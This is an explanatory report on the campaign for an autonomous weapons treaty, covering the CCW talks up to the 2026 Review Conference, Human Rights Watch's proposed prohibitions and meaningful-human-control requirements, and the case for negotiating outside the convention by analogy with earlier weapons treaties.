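# Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and the case for an autonomous weapons treaty outside the CCW

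## The campaign, the weapons convention and the stalled talks

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. Human Rights Watch was one of its founders, and much of the coalition's legal argument comes from reports that Human Rights Watch writes with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who advises Human Rights Watch on arms and teaches at the clinic, has written many of these reports and was the main author of *An Agenda for Action* (2022). States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In *An Agenda for Action*, Human Rights Watch and the clinic judged that these talks were unlikely to produce a treaty and that willing states should negotiate one elsewhere.

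An autonomous weapons system, once activated, selects and engages targets using sensor data, without a human choosing each target. Human Rights Watch (2025) described how software takes in camera images, radar signatures, heat shapes and other data, identifies a target, and fires without an operator's approval or review. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", while diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft before government experts in December 2025, characterises LAWS as weapons combined with technical components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The experts later excluded cases in which the person who plans or carries out an attack decides on the specific target and the timing. On that reading, if a crew picks out a building and fires a missile at it, the missile would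 fall outside the term, however advanced its guidance.

The campaign has four main objections to autonomous weapons. The first concerns dignity, because a machine that matches a person to a target profile kills without any grasp of what a life is worth. The second is legal, because the laws of war require an attacker to tell civilians from fighters and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and campaigners hold that this takes human judgement of the situation. The third is that there may be nobody to hold responsible if the weapon kills the wrong people, since the commander and the programmer can each plausibly say that they did not foresee it. Finally, campaigners expect an arms race, in which governments that risk fewer of their own soldiers resort to force more easily.

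### How the convention works

States adopted the CCW in 1980, and 128 of them are now parties. The main treaty contains general provisions, while five protocols set the rules on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. States join each protocol separately, so a sixth, on autonomous weapons, would bind only those that chose to join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026. Treaty supporters often cite it because it banned a weapon before armies used it widely, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) called it proof of "how effective preventive regulation can be". But states have not adopted a new protocol since the one on explosive remnants of war in 2003.

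The parties meet once a year, and about every five years they hold a Review Conference, which makes the larger decisions. To work on a new weapon, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts and give it a mandate, a few sentences that set out what the group should produce and by when. The group reports back but cannot adopt a protocol itself. Much of CCW diplomacy is about single words in mandates, because those words determine whether diplomats spend the next years writing a treaty or talking about one.

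The CCW and its talks work by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. A single state can block a decision over procedure as well as substance. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting only if the parties restricted what observers could do. The meeting went ahead informally as a result, according to Varella (2024) in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, written for the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. The next year's meeting followed a shortened format without a general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

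The convention gives a majority one way to start negotiations. Under Article 8, a state or group of states can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority agrees, which today means 65, a negotiating conference follows, open to all states, including non-parties. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended this route if consensus failed. Finishing the negotiations is harder, because Article 8 requires the conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus.

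### Talks from 2014 to 2026

Experts held three informal meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then created the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the group has met since 2017. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reported in 2021 that members still disagreed on the basic question of whether existing international law regulates these weapons clearly enough or whether states need new rules, standards or best practices.

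The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was supposed to settle what came next. Beforehand, in *Momentum towards a new legal framework*, Stop Killer Robots had called it the CCW's "final chance" to show that it was an appropriate forum. The conference told the experts to "consider proposals" but did not make a treaty the goal. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as the coalition then called itself, accused a minority including the United States and Russia of using the consensus rule "to hold the majority of states hostage". The experts met for two weeks in 2022, one in March and one in July. Russia blocked the agenda of the March session, which pushed delegates into informal talks.

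In 2023 the parties gave the group a somewhat stronger mandate. They asked it to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and added "without prejudging its nature". The second phrase made agreement possible, since an "instrument" can be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted the elements as a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but in den Bosch said in March of that year that states would realistically miss the deadline, ThePrint reported.

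The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of in den Bosch's later remarks to the Review Conference's preparatory committee. The report characterises the weapons, affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control, and restricts systems that cannot comply. It also lists practical measures, of which the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) mentions limits on target types and on an operation's duration and area, a way to switch the weapon off where feasible, and safeguards against operators' tendency to trust the machine too much.

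Agreement required major concessions. Human Rights Watch complained that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The changes removed references to design, development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed the scope from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict. The Red Cross observed that the experts had agreed on no specific bans and had mostly restated general principles. Human Rights Watch still thought the text was good enough to start negotiations.

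### Counting the supporters

Campaigners and journalists quote several figures for the number of states in favour, and the figures measure different things.

The broadest show of support for negotiations comes from the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority and where all UN members can vote, whether or not they belong to the CCW. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The resolution did not require the instrument to be binding, so some of the 163 may not want a treaty. Earlier resolutions had drawn similar support. Stop Killer Robots recorded 161 votes in favour of one in 2024, and another received 156 in 2025. After the 2025 vote, Stop Killer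 Robots urged states to begin negotiations "with all those who are willing to do so".

The usual figure for states that support binding rules is 130. Automated Decision Research, the coalition's own monitoring arm, reports in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that this many have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument since it began counting, though such support commits a government to little. The campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, told Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, that about a dozen states oppose such an instrument.

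The same monitors' figure of 76, from September 2026, is narrower. It covers states that had said, alone or in a joint statement, that they would move to negotiations on the basis of the experts' text. Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 parties, more than the 65 that Article 8 requires. But 47 of the 76 had joined a statement, delivered by Brazil, that spoke of working "towards a consensus outcome", and signing it did not commit a government to outvoting Russia. Some of the 76 had not explicitly backed a legal instrument either. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most in the formal sessions of March 2026, only 13 supported a legal instrument, while 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

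The last figure comes from the Review Conference itself. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots issued a statement titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The 98 may include states that are not parties to the CCW, which can attend its meetings as observers but have no say in its decisions. The headline does not separate the two groups, and news agencies wrote of "around 100" or "nearly 100" countries without giving a breakdown. The figure therefore does not establish that 98 of the 128 parties, or about three-quarters, supported a treaty. There is good evidence from other sources that most parties wanted to negotiate.

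### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with several drafts of a new mandate in circulation. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the first proposal, which gave the expert group 25 days in 2027 to negotiate a protocol and submit the draft that year, as *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported in October. A draft of 23 October by Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, provided for 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States responded on 4 November by proposing a non-binding document. 日本時事新聞 compared all three proposals with the conference's eventual decision.

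| Mandate | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Draft protocol | 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | Draft protocol | 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Decision of 21 November | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

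The most detailed account of how the bottom row came about is by Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. He writes that Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, but that a clear majority still backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, according to Løvold, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which drafters use to mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

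On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen in the closed meeting, and nobody seemed sure what it was. After midnight the majority made a series of concessions. The framework protocol became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements and no such presumption. At around 2 a.m. the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were gone by 3.30 a.m. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the remaining text as a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

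News agency reports support the main points of Løvold's account. In the AFP report that ran as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), conference president Julien Thöni, a Swiss diplomat, confirmed that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate". Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), blamed Russia's opposition for weakening the outcome. It also reported that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings and that negotiators had spent hours overnight on a handful of words. The final document records, without naming any country, that the parties adopted neither an agenda nor rules of procedure. Only Løvold reports the sequence of drafts during the night and Russia's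 objection to those particular words, and he marks the objection as hearsay. His headline blames the United States equally, but he reports no specific American objection from the last hours, though the American preference for a non-binding text is on record.

Løvold's claim that the instrument has "no clear content" is harsher than the document warrants. Under the mandate, the experts must set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how states should implement them, and consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. They must also recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Thöni told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the law can forbid and which it can regulate, although the text no longer included the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

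Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, since Guterres had wanted a binding deal that year, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". It had asked for a one-year deadline and had said before the conference that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". States that the coalition counts as supporters accepted such a mandate anyway. A diplomat from one country that wanted new law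 told Reuters that the result was disappointing "but could have been much worse".

Nakamitsu's view has some support when the new mandate is compared with the one from 2023. The experts have two years to write the instrument itself, starting from elements that the conference formally endorsed, whereas the 2023 mandate gave them three years just to collect elements. The coalition's complaint is stronger on whether the instrument will be legally binding, because the conference postponed that question and the parties will still decide it by consensus. The experts meet again on 1 March 2027 and must adopt their 2028 report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can keep a recommendation for a protocol out of it. Even if the report included one, the parties would need consensus to act on it.

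## What the campaign's treaty would prohibit and require

The November 2026 Review Conference agreed to more talks but made no firm commitment to restrict autonomous weapons. Docherty and her students at the Harvard clinic drafted the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' proposal for a treaty, *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (November 2019). It sets out obligations and leaves the exact wording to negotiators. In February 2020 Docherty added a companion paper with the same title that answers frequently asked questions. In both papers, "fully autonomous weapons" means weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, so the treaty would not ban all autonomous weapons systems.

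### Scope and obligations

The treaty would apply to every autonomous weapons system, including those already in use, but being covered would not in itself make a weapon illegal. Docherty made the scope this wide so that states would have to examine all such systems and no dangerous type would escape regulation.

A general obligation would require states to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. It would regulate conduct rather than a type of machine, so drafters would not have to predict future technology. It would also guide the interpretation of the treaty's other provisions. Docherty chose the phrase "use of force", which appears in human rights law as well as the laws of war, so that the obligation would also bind police forces.

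The treaty would prohibit the development, production and use of two classes of weapon. The first is systems that by design select and engage targets without meaningful human control, for example because they are too complex for their users to understand or can change critical settings without human authorisation. The second is systems that target people, which would be banned even if a human had meaningful control. Such a system relies on a target profile, a set of sensor data such as weight, heat or sound that represents a person. Besides the campaign's objection about dignity, Docherty argues that a profile can single out people by age, gender or other traits even if its makers did not intend it. The 2019 paper presented this second ban only as something the treaty "could" contain, but three months later Docherty listed it as part of the proposal.

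Positive obligations would require states to use all other systems within the treaty's scope only with meaningful human control. For example, operators might have to understand a system before activating it, or limit where and for how long it operates. These rules address weapons that are lawful in themselves but that an army could misuse. An anti-tank drone might be acceptable over an empty stretch of front for half an hour, but not over a town for a week. Diplomats call this combination of prohibition and regulation a two-tier approach.

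The scope of the first prohibition depends on how it treats machine learning. The companion paper lists "those that apply force based on machine learning" as an example of systems too complex to understand. Read literally, this would ban any drone that uses a trained neural network to recognise tanks, which is now a common technique. A later report by Human Rights Watch and the clinic, published in October 2020, mentions only complex systems whose learning algorithms would make their effects unpredictable or inexplicable. That version fits better with the campaign's assurance that its restrictions are narrow, but negotiators would still have to decide how much unpredictability to allow.

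### Meaningful human control

Docherty describes human control as a spectrum and says that switching a weapon on is not enough to make control meaningful. She divides human control into decision-making, technological and operational components.

Under the decision-making components, operators should understand who and what is in the area and what the system might identify as a target, and they need enough time to judge whether an attack is lawful. For instance, an operator who knows that the software sometimes mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles can decide not to use it over farmland.

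Technological components are features of the weapon. It should behave as its users expect, perform consistently, pass on relevant information and allow a human to intervene after activation. The operator can then call off the attack if civilians walk into the area or the enemy surrenders.

Operational components limit where and for how long the weapon operates, and what it can target. They can also limit the time between a human's legal assessment and the strike, because the assessment goes out of date. For example, civilians may be on a road at noon even if a commander found none there at dawn.

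Docherty says that no single component is sufficient and that they often work in combination. She leaves it to the negotiating states to decide which components a weapon must have and how much of each.

### Two weapons under the proposal

Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun detect incoming rockets or missiles and shoot them down. Sensors select the targets, so both systems would fall within the treaty's scope. Neither seems to belong to a prohibited class, because they attack munitions rather than people, operate within tight limits in a relatively controlled environment, and allow a human to override them. Docherty thinks the final treaty is unlikely to restrict them. The positive obligations would still apply, so a navy could violate the treaty by leaving a Phalanx running near civilian air traffic without trained operators.

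The same rules would ban a drone that selects and attacks people on its own. Suppose an operator sends one over a trench for ten minutes, after checking that only enemy soldiers are there, and can recall it at any moment. The drone attacks any heat source shaped like a human body. The operator arguably has meaningful control, but the treaty would still ban the drone, even if it were more accurate, because its target profile represents people. If the software looked for tanks instead, the treaty would regulate the drone rather than ban it, even though a hit would kill the crew. If the operator picked out each soldier on a screen, the drone would not be an autonomous weapons system.

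This rule is easy to apply, but the campaign has to justify treating the soldier in the trench differently from the soldier in the tank. It relies mainly on its ethical objection about dignity. The practical argument is that sensors can identify a tank more reliably than they can tell a fighter from a civilian or from someone trying to surrender. Better technology would weaken only the practical argument.

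### Models in existing law

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (October 2020) argues that drafters could adapt most of these provisions from existing treaties. The model for the general obligation is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians. Its Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times, and later articles turn that principle into specific bans and precautions. The Arms Trade Treaty is a model for positive obligations because it requires exporting states to assess the risk that a buyer will use the weapons to violate the law. The treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions ban development and production as well as use, and they also apply in peacetime.

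The closest precedent is the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. It bans mines set off by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control after seeing who is there. Human Rights Watch uses this distinction as a model for banning weapons that lack human control. The treaty may be an even better model for the ban on targeting people, because it outlaws anti-personnel mines, which in effect apply force to anything with the weight of a person, but not mines designed for vehicles.

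Human Rights Watch's own models for the ban on targeting people are weaker. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protect dignity in general terms. The cluster munitions convention mentions victims' dignity, but in connection with helping them after an attack. Human Rights Watch also cites a Harvard survey of 36 sets of AI principles, 64 percent of which called for human control of technology, but such principles do not bind governments.

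*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), another joint report by Human Rights Watch and the clinic, extends the argument to policing. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows the police to use lethal force only as a last resort and in proportion to the threat. The report argues that machines could not make those judgements. It adds that armed machines could deter people from joining peaceful protests, that building and using them could involve mass surveillance, and that victims might have no remedy if nobody were responsible. These arguments support the campaign's choice of a treaty that covers police as well as armies.

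### The experts' text of 2026

The text that the CCW's experts adopted in September 2026 has a similar structure. Three days earlier, Docherty told them on behalf of Human Rights Watch that the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations was a "valuable framework". Its paragraph on control included the operational limits and the off switch, as well as a limit on the number of engagements and a rule that only a human may change the weapon's targets or mission. These largely match the operational and technological components of 2019.

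The final characterisation covers weapons and other technology "capable of" attacking without an operator's intervention and causing loss of life. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari argues that "capable" could bring in sensors and data systems that might contribute to an attack. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for example, a weather station whose data a missile battery can do without. The group's chair had told delegates on 31 August that the new wording meant the same, but Sari disagrees. If Sari is right, the text covers more supporting equipment than the campaign asked for, although the condition about loss of life makes it narrower in another respect.

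The exclusion for targets that the attackers choose themselves also covers a "specific group of targets". According to a United Nations transcript of the session before the adoption, the chair explained that this means a group the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system decides which members to attack, the text still applies. The drone over the trench is a borderline case, because an army could argue that its operator had chosen the platoon in that trench, and the text might then not apply. The text would apply to a drone that searches a wider area for anyone with a human shape, but would not ban it for that reason alone.

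| Issue | Campaign's proposal | Experts' text of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Meaningful human control | Control and human judgement |
| Systems that lack control by design | Explicit prohibition | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law |
| Systems that target people | Prohibition | No specific prohibition |
| Situations | Armed conflict and policing | Armed conflict |
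| Development | Prohibition for both banned classes | No reference to design or development |

The rows on prohibitions matter most to the campaign. Human Rights Watch had objected that the December 2025 draft largely repeated existing humanitarian law, and had asked for explicit bans on systems that inherently lack human control and on systems that target people. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) also proposed to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly", and to limit other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. That limit would allow attacks on tanks, but not on a house or bridge that becomes a lawful target only because of how the enemy uses it.

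The late deletion of the words "predictability" and "explainability", which Human Rights Watch criticised, may have done less damage. According to the chair's summary in a United Nations transcript, the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances, which preserves part of the campaign's decision-making component. Docherty had also urged the experts to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the transcript of the final day, Türkiye quotes the phrase as "control and human judgment", so the experts apparently did not follow her advice. A government could therefore claim that the control need not be human.

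Docherty told the experts that the missing prohibitions could wait for negotiations. Waiting made sense while a mandate to negotiate a protocol seemed achievable, but the prohibitions will be hard to add by consensus. Russia told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans, and that each state should decide on its own forms of human control.

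### Vagueness and civilian research

Some critics consider meaningful human control too abstract to serve as a legal standard. Docherty replies that the law often relies on such standards. Commanders can be criminally liable for the acts of subordinates under their "effective command and control", and courts have worked out what such phrases mean case by case. She prefers "control" to "judgment" because it covers both making a decision and acting on it, and "meaningful" because it rules out a merely formal role.

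Her comparison is persuasive for the general obligation, but less so for the ban on systems that lack control by design. A court applying "effective control" looks back at what a commander did, whereas a defence ministry would need to know whether a design was legal before development began. Case law does not always settle such questions either. The International Court of Justice required "effective control" in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, while the Yugoslavia tribunal later adopted a looser test of "overall control" for a related question. Governments can also agree on a phrase without agreeing on its meaning. In the 2026 talks, Türkiye accepted the references to control but stated for the record that they created no new legal standard. This objection applies less to the ban on targeting people, because it is usually easier to establish whether a profile represents a person than whether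 someone's control over the weapon is meaningful.

The other objection is that a ban on development would hold back civilian research. Docherty answers that the ban would cover only work on technology that can be used only in fully autonomous weapons, or that developers explicitly intend for them. Human Rights Watch points out that the chemical and biological weapons conventions protect peaceful research, and that the CCW's ban on blinding lasers did not stop eye surgeons from using lasers.

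This is a good answer for civilian research, but the ban might restrain very little military research. Software that recognises and follows a person can be used in a rescue drone as well as an armed one. Almost all such software has more than one use, and a developer can avoid stating a forbidden intention. In practice the treaty would mostly take effect later, when a manufacturer combines the software with a weapon. Docherty's proposal covers that stage because it would prohibit producing weapons from dual-use technology if they lacked meaningful human control.

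## The case for negotiating outside the convention

States have never formally negotiated the campaign's proposed bans in Geneva, and Docherty blames the CCW. In Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action*, she and her students at the Harvard clinic identify four defects in the convention. Its parties lack a common purpose, decide by consensus, work without deadlines, and in some cases try to silence campaigners. Docherty then examines the negotiations that produced treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and finds that they had a common purpose, voting, deadlines and wide participation. She concludes that supporters of a treaty should leave the CCW and either run their own conference outside the UN (an independent process) or ask the UN General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote (a General Assembly process).

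### Four defects

By 2022 most CCW parties wanted a treaty, while the United States and a few other military powers preferred voluntary standards and Russia opposed any new rules. At the July 2022 session, Russia, India and the United States argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Russia added that such weapons cannot "panic", and Cuba replied that the human tendency to panic might be a good thing. Docherty argues that more discussion could not resolve these differences, because some governments were promoting the weapons that others hoped to ban.

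Docherty considers consensus the main difficulty, because any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision that the other 127 support. In March 2022, Russia objected to the agenda, saying that sanctions prevented its diplomats from travelling to Geneva, and its objection took up two of the session's five days. Every party formally has the same veto, but Docherty argues that powerful states use it freely, while a small state that blocks a decision risks alienating allies it depends on.

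The lack of deadlines made it easy to delay. Most states supported a German proposal for 20 days of meetings in 2023, but Russia and a few others objected, and the parties settled on 10. Participation was also disputed. In July 2022, Russia and India interrupted a non-governmental organisation while it was commenting on the experts' draft report. The chair let the organisation continue, but Russia tried again on the last day.

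Of the four complaints, the one about deadlines is now the weakest. The parties later told the experts to finish by the 2026 Review Conference, and Stop Killer Robots (2024) reminded them that this was a test they had set themselves. The experts met the deadline by agreeing on a text, but the conference did not open treaty negotiations. A deadline for a report puts little pressure on a state that wants no treaty. The other defects persisted. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia even kept observers, including the European Union, out of the conference. Most of Docherty's case therefore rests on the objection to consensus, since a majority that could vote would not need its opponents to share its purpose.

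### How states negotiated the three earlier treaties

The landmine treaty came after the CCW's First Review Conference tightened the rules on anti-personnel mines but failed to ban them. Less than six months later, in October 1996, Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa for states that had endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban. According to Human Rights Watch, 75 states attended. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by challenging them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Canada led the resulting Ottawa Process with ten other states, including Austria, Mexico, Norway and South Africa.

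Governments worked on the treaty at meetings in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels in the first half of 1997. The Brussels Declaration then committed its signatories to negotiate a ban by the end of the year. States that signed it could participate fully in the final negotiations in Oslo that September, while the rest could only observe. Any substantive change to the draft needed a two-thirds majority. The organisers took this rule from the conference that negotiated the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, but they never had to apply it. The participants adopted the treaty on 18 September, less than a year after Axworthy's challenge, and 121 states signed it in December.

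Norway used the same method for cluster munitions. At the CCW's Third Review Conference in 2006, months after Israel had used these weapons extensively in Lebanon, several states opposed a proposal to negotiate a protocol on them. On the conference's last day, Norway announced its own process. Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru joined Norway in the core group that ran it. At the first conference of that process, in Oslo in February 2007, 46 states endorsed a declaration that set the end of 2008 as the deadline for a treaty.

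The core group wrote the drafts and revised them after each of the following conferences, in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. It avoided the square brackets that would later fill the CCW's draft mandate in November 2026. States had to endorse the Wellington Declaration to take part in the final negotiations in Dublin, which meant accepting the core group's draft as the starting point. The rules again allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, and the conference president could put the whole treaty to a vote. The 107 participating states adopted it by acclamation on 30 May 2008.

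Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban were frustrated with a different forum, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose 2015 Review Conference failed to reach consensus on a final declaration. Norway, Mexico and Austria had hosted conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, and 127 states signed a resulting pledge. After the Review Conference, 138 members of the General Assembly voted to set up a working group, which recommended a treaty. In 2016 the Assembly voted to convene a negotiating conference. *An Agenda for Action* gives 123 votes in favour, but Human Rights Watch (2021), in *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, gives 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions. The higher figure appears to be from the earlier vote in the First Committee.

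The conference met in New York for one week in March 2017 and three weeks in June and July. States did not have to sign a declaration to attend, but the resolution had already set the goal of a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away. The treaty passed by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and 1 abstention.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
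|---|---|---|---|
| Failed forum | CCW | CCW | NPT |
| Lead states | Canada and ten others | Norway and six others | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa |
| Statement of purpose | Ottawa and Brussels declarations | Oslo and Wellington declarations | General Assembly resolution |
| Deadline | End of 1997 | End of 2008 | Sessions in 2017 |
| Majority for decisions of substance | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
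| States in final negotiations | 120 | 107 | 124 |
| Launch to adoption | Under 12 months | 15 months | 7 months |

### What the declarations and the voting rule do

An entry declaration is awkward for a government that opposes the treaty. To vote in the final negotiations, it must sign the declaration and so publicly promise to help finish a treaty it would rather prevent. If it doesn't sign, it can only observe. Russia and China stayed out of all three negotiations.

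A declaration cannot keep out a government that signs it and then tries to weaken the treaty. The United States took part in the landmine negotiations and proposed a geographic exception, looser definitions and reservations that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force. Under the two-thirds rule, it would have needed 80 votes to insert its exception if all 120 states had voted. In a consensus forum, it could have blocked any treaty without the exception, leaving the other 119 states to choose between a weaker treaty and none.

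The decision rule affects bargaining even if nobody calls a vote, because it changes what happens when talks break down. Under consensus, a breakdown leaves things as they are, which suits a state that wants no treaty, so supporters of a treaty have more to lose. According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours of the 2026 Review Conference because they feared leaving with nothing.

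If the participants can vote, a state that alone refuses every compromise may end up with a text that contains none of its proposals, so it does better to offer its support in exchange for a modest change. The majority still has to bargain because it needs two-thirds of the votes. In Dublin, with all 107 states voting, adoption would have taken 72 votes, so blocking the treaty would have taken at least 36 states.

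Docherty argues that the prospect of a vote encouraged compromise in both independent processes. That is plausible but hard to prove from these two cases, because the participants had already pledged to pursue a ban and might have agreed anyway. The nuclear negotiations provide more direct evidence. The Dutch vote alone would have prevented adoption under consensus, but under the two-thirds rule, with all 124 states voting, blocking the treaty would have taken 42 votes.

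The nuclear-armed states and their allies could not easily have defeated the treaty by attending the negotiations, either. If all 35 states that voted against the 2016 resolution had come to New York and joined the Netherlands in voting against the treaty, the result would have been 122 to 36, or 77 per cent in favour. They might, however, have persuaded other delegations to accept a weaker text.

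The 70 CCW parties that backed negotiations on autonomous weapons in September 2026 made up 55 per cent of the convention's 128 parties, 16 fewer than the 86 needed for two-thirds. At a conference that states choose to join, the other 58 would count only if they attended. Such conferences also normally exclude abstentions from the calculation, so 70 supporters would have a two-thirds majority as long as no more than 35 states voted against them. If only the dozen or so states that the campaign regards as opponents voted no, the 70 would have about 85 per cent of the vote.

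It is less certain that all 70 would attend a conference outside the CCW. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready for negotiations "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research. A government that holds that position could still decline to negotiate elsewhere.

The organisers would also find it harder to write an entry declaration than Canada did, because a two-tier treaty is more complicated than a ban on anti-personnel mines. Stanciuc reported that in November 2026 France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. A declaration that insisted on binding prohibitions might exclude both, while a looser one would let governments that want little more than guidelines vote on the text.

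### Independent process or General Assembly process

*An Agenda for Action* recommends leaving the CCW but does not choose between the General Assembly and an independent process. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* compares the two more closely. Nearly every state belongs to the General Assembly, so opponents would find it harder to dismiss a treaty negotiated there. The authority of an independent process depends on the states that join, which is why Human Rights Watch stresses that the earlier core groups included countries from several regions and that affected countries took part.

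Campaigners had much better access to the independent processes. In the landmine talks, a US negotiator complained of "a free for all" in which non-governmental organisations sat at the table with almost the same status as governments. In the cluster munition negotiations, they could speak and circulate legal analysis, but could not formally propose wording or take part in adopting the treaty. In the nuclear negotiations, they could attend the open sessions but, like the Red Cross, not the closed meetings that settled the text. Human Rights Watch calls this exclusion "a serious omission".

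Governments that support a treaty would also have more control over the text in an independent process. The core group writes the draft, and the declaration can require states to accept that draft before they take part. The General Assembly sets no such condition. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the 2017 conference, but Russia and the United States could attend one on autonomous weapons and propose amendments every day. Supporters would have to vote those amendments down, which would mean keeping enough undecided states on their side throughout.

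The General Assembly route is usually slower, according to Human Rights Watch. The nuclear treaty took only seven months from resolution to adoption, but the conferences and working group that preceded the resolution took several years. That comparison may be too pessimistic for autonomous weapons, because diplomats have spent more than a decade on the subject and have an agreed text to start from. Officials from 96 countries attended the Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

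The Assembly's broad remit is another advantage for the campaign. Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that negotiations there could give more weight to ethics, human rights law, proliferation and regional stability, which the CCW had neglected. This breadth matters because the treaty is meant to cover policing as well as war. An independent process could have an equally broad scope, but its organisers would have to persuade each participant to accept it.

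### The campaign's changing choice of forum

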